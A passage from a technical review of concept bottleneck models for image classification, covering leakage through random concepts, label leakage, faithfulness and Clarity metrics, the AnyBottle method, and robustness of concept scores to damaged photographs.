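The product $W_f W_c$ is itself a weight matrix, so the model can act as an ordinary linear classifier on the activations, provided the concept layer preserves the information needed for classification.

Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, showed when even random concepts preserve everything. Suppose a layer has $d$ activations, but they always lie in a flat space with only $m$ dimensions. We can then write $a = Uz$, where $z$ is a list of $m$ numbers and $U$ is a fixed table. Let $P$ contain the random weights of $K$ concepts, with $K$ at least $m$. The scores are

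$$c = Pa = (PU)z .$$

With random weights, the columns of $PU$ are almost certain to be independent, so no two values of $z$ give the same scores. The table therefore has a left inverse, $(PU)^\dagger$, and

$$a = U(PU)^\dagger c .$$

If the original class scores were $W_g a$, a final layer with weights $W_g U (PU)^\dagger$ gives exactly the same scores. The same holds if each concept score passes through a reversible function that the final classifier can undo.

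For example, take a layer with three activations in which the third is always the sum of the first two, so that $m = 2$. We give it two meaningless concepts:

- "pizza" $= 3a_1 + 2a_2 - a_3$
- "flea" $= -a_1 - a_2 + 2a_3$

A photograph with activations (2, 1, 3) scores 5 for "pizza" and 3 for "flea". Because $a_3 = a_1 + a_2$, the two scores always equal $2a_1 + a_2$ and $a_1 + a_2$. Their difference gives $a_1 = 5 - 3 = 2$, and twice the second score minus the first gives $a_2 = 2 \times 3 - 5 = 1$.

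Suppose the black box calculates its zebra score as $2a_1 - 3a_2 + a_3$, which is 4 for this photograph. The bottleneck gets the same score for every photograph by calculating 5 × "pizza" − 7 × "flea", which here is 25 − 21 = 4. Its explanation would be that pizza is evidence for a zebra and fleas are evidence against one.

Activations in real networks probably lie near a curved surface, so a linear layer may not recover them exactly. But the number of random concepts needed depends mainly on the surface's dimension and only weakly on the number of activations. In experiments on small photographs in 100 classes, Schmalwasser and colleagues found that accuracy approached that of the original network as they added random concepts. Models with real concepts did only slightly better than models of the same size with random concepts, and the pattern was similar for birds.

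This doesn't prove that the real concepts are wrong. A model with good concept scores could have the same accuracy as one with bad scores, so we can't use accuracy to distinguish them.

Tapli and colleagues propose adding a non-linear step inside the concept layer so that the two layers no longer reduce to one. This removes the algebraic shortcut, but I doubt it forces the model to use the concepts as people understand them. Koh's bird models computed concept scores with deep non-linear networks and still had leakage.

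### Labels that give the class away

VLG-CBM originally had a more direct form of leakage. To save time, it assigned each concept to certain classes, looked for the concept only in photographs of those classes, and automatically labeled it "absent" in all other photographs.

Suppose the phrase "bird pizza" belongs to only one species of crow, and Grounding DINO wrongly finds it in most photographs of that crow. Nobody checks the other species, so all of their labels are "absent". The easiest way to predict these labels is to recognise the crow. The same would happen with "black wings", even though many other birds have them.

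De Santis and colleagues tested this by replacing all the bird concepts with random phrases of this kind. VLG-CBM still came close to the black box's accuracy with only one or two concepts per decision. When they looked for every concept in every photograph (the modified version in the table above), accuracy fell substantially for both real and random concepts.

Limiting the number of concepts helps because it prevents the final layer from combining many scores to recover the activations. In the zebra example, a model allowed only one concept could use "pizza" or "flea" but couldn't calculate the difference between them. The bird experiment fits this explanation. With three to five concepts per decision, the Mechanistic CBM was more accurate with real concepts than with random words. With ten or more, the two were about equally accurate. Even with few concepts, the random-word models did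 much better than guessing, so a limit reduces leakage but doesn't eliminate it.

### Checking the concept scores themselves

Schmalwasser and colleagues therefore measure the concept scores directly. They call a concept layer faithful if its scores match the true concepts in the photographs as closely as possible, although the word usually refers to what the model computes.

One cause of bad scores is that the separate concept pictures don't look like the photographs the model has to classify. To measure this difference, the researchers train a classifier to tell the two sets apart from their activations. If it is wrong in a fraction $\epsilon$ of cases, they estimate the difference as $2(1 - 2\epsilon)$. This is 0 if the classifier can only guess, 1.6 if it is wrong 10% of the time and 2 if it is never wrong. On Elements, the coloured shapes that Nicolson's team used to test TCAV, this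 estimate correlated above 0.9 with the drop in concept accuracy between the two sets. Calculating it requires no concept labels for the photographs.

The other cause is systematic error in automatic labels. Let $\tilde c(x)$ be the automatic label for a photograph, $c^*(x)$ the true one and $f_j(x)$ the value of activation $j$. For the usual kind of concept layer, the errors do no harm on average if

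$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\tilde c(x) - c^*(x))\, f_j(x)\big] = 0 \quad \text{for every } j .$$

Errors unrelated to the activations can therefore cancel out. But if a program labels every stretch of water "boat", its errors coincide with the activations for water, and the concept layer learns to detect water. The researchers measure both the size of the errors and their correlation with the activations, which requires the true labels.

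Two further tests evaluated the concept layers on Elements. One trained the final layer on the concept scores as usual, and the other used a fixed rule that is correct when the scores measure the intended concepts. Guessing would be right 2.8% of the time.

| Source of concept labels | Concept accuracy | Learned final layer | Fixed correct rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels, same kind of picture | 100% | 100% | 100% |
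| True labels, very different pictures | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| True labels, 25% randomly changed | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| DINOv3 | 58% | 100% | 78% |
| Grounding DINO | 85% | 100% | 4% |

The failures showed up only with the fixed rule, because the learned final layer masked them all. Results with the fixed rule also confirmed that random errors did little damage. Grounding DINO's 85% is misleadingly high, because most concepts are absent from a picture of a single shape and it often failed to detect the ones that were present.

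The new correlation measure would not have predicted the worst result, because its average was slightly better for Grounding DINO (0.142) than for CLIP (0.152) or DINOv3 (0.155). These models learned from natural photographs and may label them much more accurately than shapes on a white background, so the table doesn't measure how bad their labels are for ImageNet.

Tapli and colleagues suggest checking a list of concepts before training. They measure whether a few concepts stand out for each picture or the ratings are spread over the whole list. This can reveal an irrelevant list, but a concept can stand out and still be wrong.

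### Clarity

Panousis and Marcos (2026), in *Clarity*, combine three properties into one score. Sparsity $S$ is the share of concepts that are inactive for a photograph, precision $P$ is the share of active concepts that human labels confirm, and accuracy $A$ is the share of correct predictions. Clarity is their harmonic mean,

$$\text{Clarity} = \frac{3}{1/S + 1/P + 1/A},$$

which is low if any of the three is low. Because it requires human labels for each photograph, they tested it on the Caltech birds and a collection of scenes, but not on ImageNet. These are some of the bird results, with all models using the workers' 312 attributes as their list of concepts:

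| Model | Accuracy | Precision | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post hoc | 55.5% | 10.9% | 0.25 |
| Label-free | 70.1% | 16.9% | 0.35 |
| Sparse selection, CLIP scores | 76.4% | 18.3% | 0.38 |
| Sparse selection, scores trained on human labels | 77.5% | 53.8% | 0.72 |

The last two models select concepts in the same way and are almost equally accurate, but the one trained on human labels is about three times as precise. For the two example birds that Panousis and Marcos show, workers had marked 28 and 30 of the 312 attributes. At that rate, choosing attributes at random would give a precision of about 9%, not much below the post hoc model's 10.9%.

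The workers' errors lower the precision of every model, and Panousis and Marcos acknowledge that the post hoc and label-free models were designed for much larger lists of concepts. Even so, CLIP seems to detect these attributes poorly. One version ranked photographs with an attribute above those without it only 54% of the time, compared with 88% for a predictor trained on the workers' labels.

The ranking among models trained on human labels is less certain. The paper reports a Clarity of 0.63 for an ordinary bottleneck, but applying the Clarity formula to the components listed for that model gives 0.71, almost the same as the best score.

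Panousis and Marcos also asked 50 people to judge from the active concepts whether a model had classified a picture correctly. Average trust in a model correlated at 0.97 with its Clarity and 0.94 with its precision. The published significance levels imply that the comparison covered only eight models, too few to establish that Clarity tracks trust better than precision alone. People could also trust a model more without getting better at spotting its errors.

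### AnyBottle and its black-box teachers

In October 2026, Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *ANYBOTTLE*, reported bottlenecks that match or exceed black-box models with far fewer concepts than earlier methods. They start with a frozen network, a sparse autoencoder's dictionary and a black-box "teacher" trained on the same network's activations. They then add one concept at a time:

1. Find the pictures on which the bottleneck's output differs most from the teacher's.
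2. Find the regions of those pictures that influence the teacher but not the bottleneck.
3. Among the features active there, add the one that best accounts for the remaining difference.

The concepts are named only after they have been chosen. The final layer also learns to classify images using any number of concepts, taken in order from the start of the list, so the model can stop adding concepts once it reaches a given confidence. It needed two concepts to reach 90% confidence on a photograph of a gorilla, and 14 to reach 95% on a difficult photograph of a polar bear.

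The table shows the difference in accuracy from the teacher, with every class counting equally.

| Pictures | Classes | Concepts | Difference from teacher (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagenette (easily distinguished objects) | 10 | 34 | +0.3 |
| Dog breeds | 10 | 37 | −1.8 |
| Machines | 15 | 110 | +0.3 |
| Animals and machines | 20 | 76 | −0.3 |
| Flowers | 102 | 166 | +1.1 |
| Skin lesions | 7 | 447 | −2.2 |

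AnyBottle closely matched its teachers on four of the six datasets and fell about two points short on dogs and skin lesions. The result for dog breeds suggests that closely related classes may be harder. On two text datasets, AnyBottle came within 0.2 points of trained teachers. Stammer and colleagues did not test it on the full ImageNet or the Caltech birds, so its small gaps are not directly comparable with the Mechanistic CBM's.

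One of the paper's experiments again shows that accuracy is weak evidence about concepts. With features chosen at random from the dictionary, the bottleneck needed 231 concepts on average instead of 145, but its accuracy was still only 2.1 points below the teacher's, compared with 0.4 for the full method. On Imagenette, random selection did about as well as the full method. It did much worse on skin lesions, at 11.7 points below the teacher.

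Matching a teacher also means copying its mistakes. If the teacher relies on a hospital tag, AnyBottle will tend to select a feature for hospital tags. Stammer and colleagues point out that a person can check a few dozen concepts for such shortcuts much more easily than thousands. They used a program to name the concepts and recommend that people check the names, but they have not yet done so systematically themselves.

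### Explanations of damaged photographs

In *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild* (November 2026), Zhang, Prasse and colleagues tested how noise, fog and missing pixels in a photograph affect concept scores. They tested a post hoc model, a label-free model and DCBM, which builds its concepts from clusters of image crops. All three used the same frozen CLIP network and were trained only on undamaged photographs. The table gives averages over ten kinds of damage at the harshest of five levels.

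| Model | ImageNet accuracy, undamaged | Accuracy, damaged | Pictures whose top concept changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCBM | 70% | 27% | 91% |
| Label-free | 75% | 35% | 83% |
| Post hoc | 72% | 32% | 82% |

On birds, accuracy fell from 75–78% to 16–29%, and the top concept changed in 89–100% of pictures. CLIP's summary of each picture changed less. On ImageNet, its average cosine similarity to the summary of the undamaged version was 0.72, where 1 means no change in direction.

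In DCBM, a small change can reorder the concepts. The concept scores are nearly equal, so the model divides each one by how much it normally varies before using it. When pixels were missing from a photograph of a cockatoo, the top concept's score fell from 0.00066 to 0.00058. The normal variation was about 0.00003, so after the division the score dropped from 4.4 to 1.6, and the model predicted an egret.

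A change in the top concept isn't always a mistake. If noise hides a zebra's stripes, the score for stripes should fall. Two concepts with nearly the same meaning could also swap places, especially in the post hoc and label-free models, which each have 4,589 concepts for ImageNet. Zhang and colleagues didn't compare the new scores with what people could still see in the damaged pictures. The practical danger is that the model still displays a list of concepts, and readers can't tell from the list that it came from bad evidence.

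They also measured how much each concept's score changes when photographs are damaged, kept only the most stable concepts and retrained the final layer on undamaged photographs. On moderately damaged photographs, this raised accuracy by 0.7–1.3 percentage points on ImageNet and 1.8–9.5 on birds. Random selections of the same size never helped, so the choice of concepts did matter here. However, on both datasets, a linear classifier that used CLIP's summary directly was more accurate than all three bottlenecks, with or without damage.
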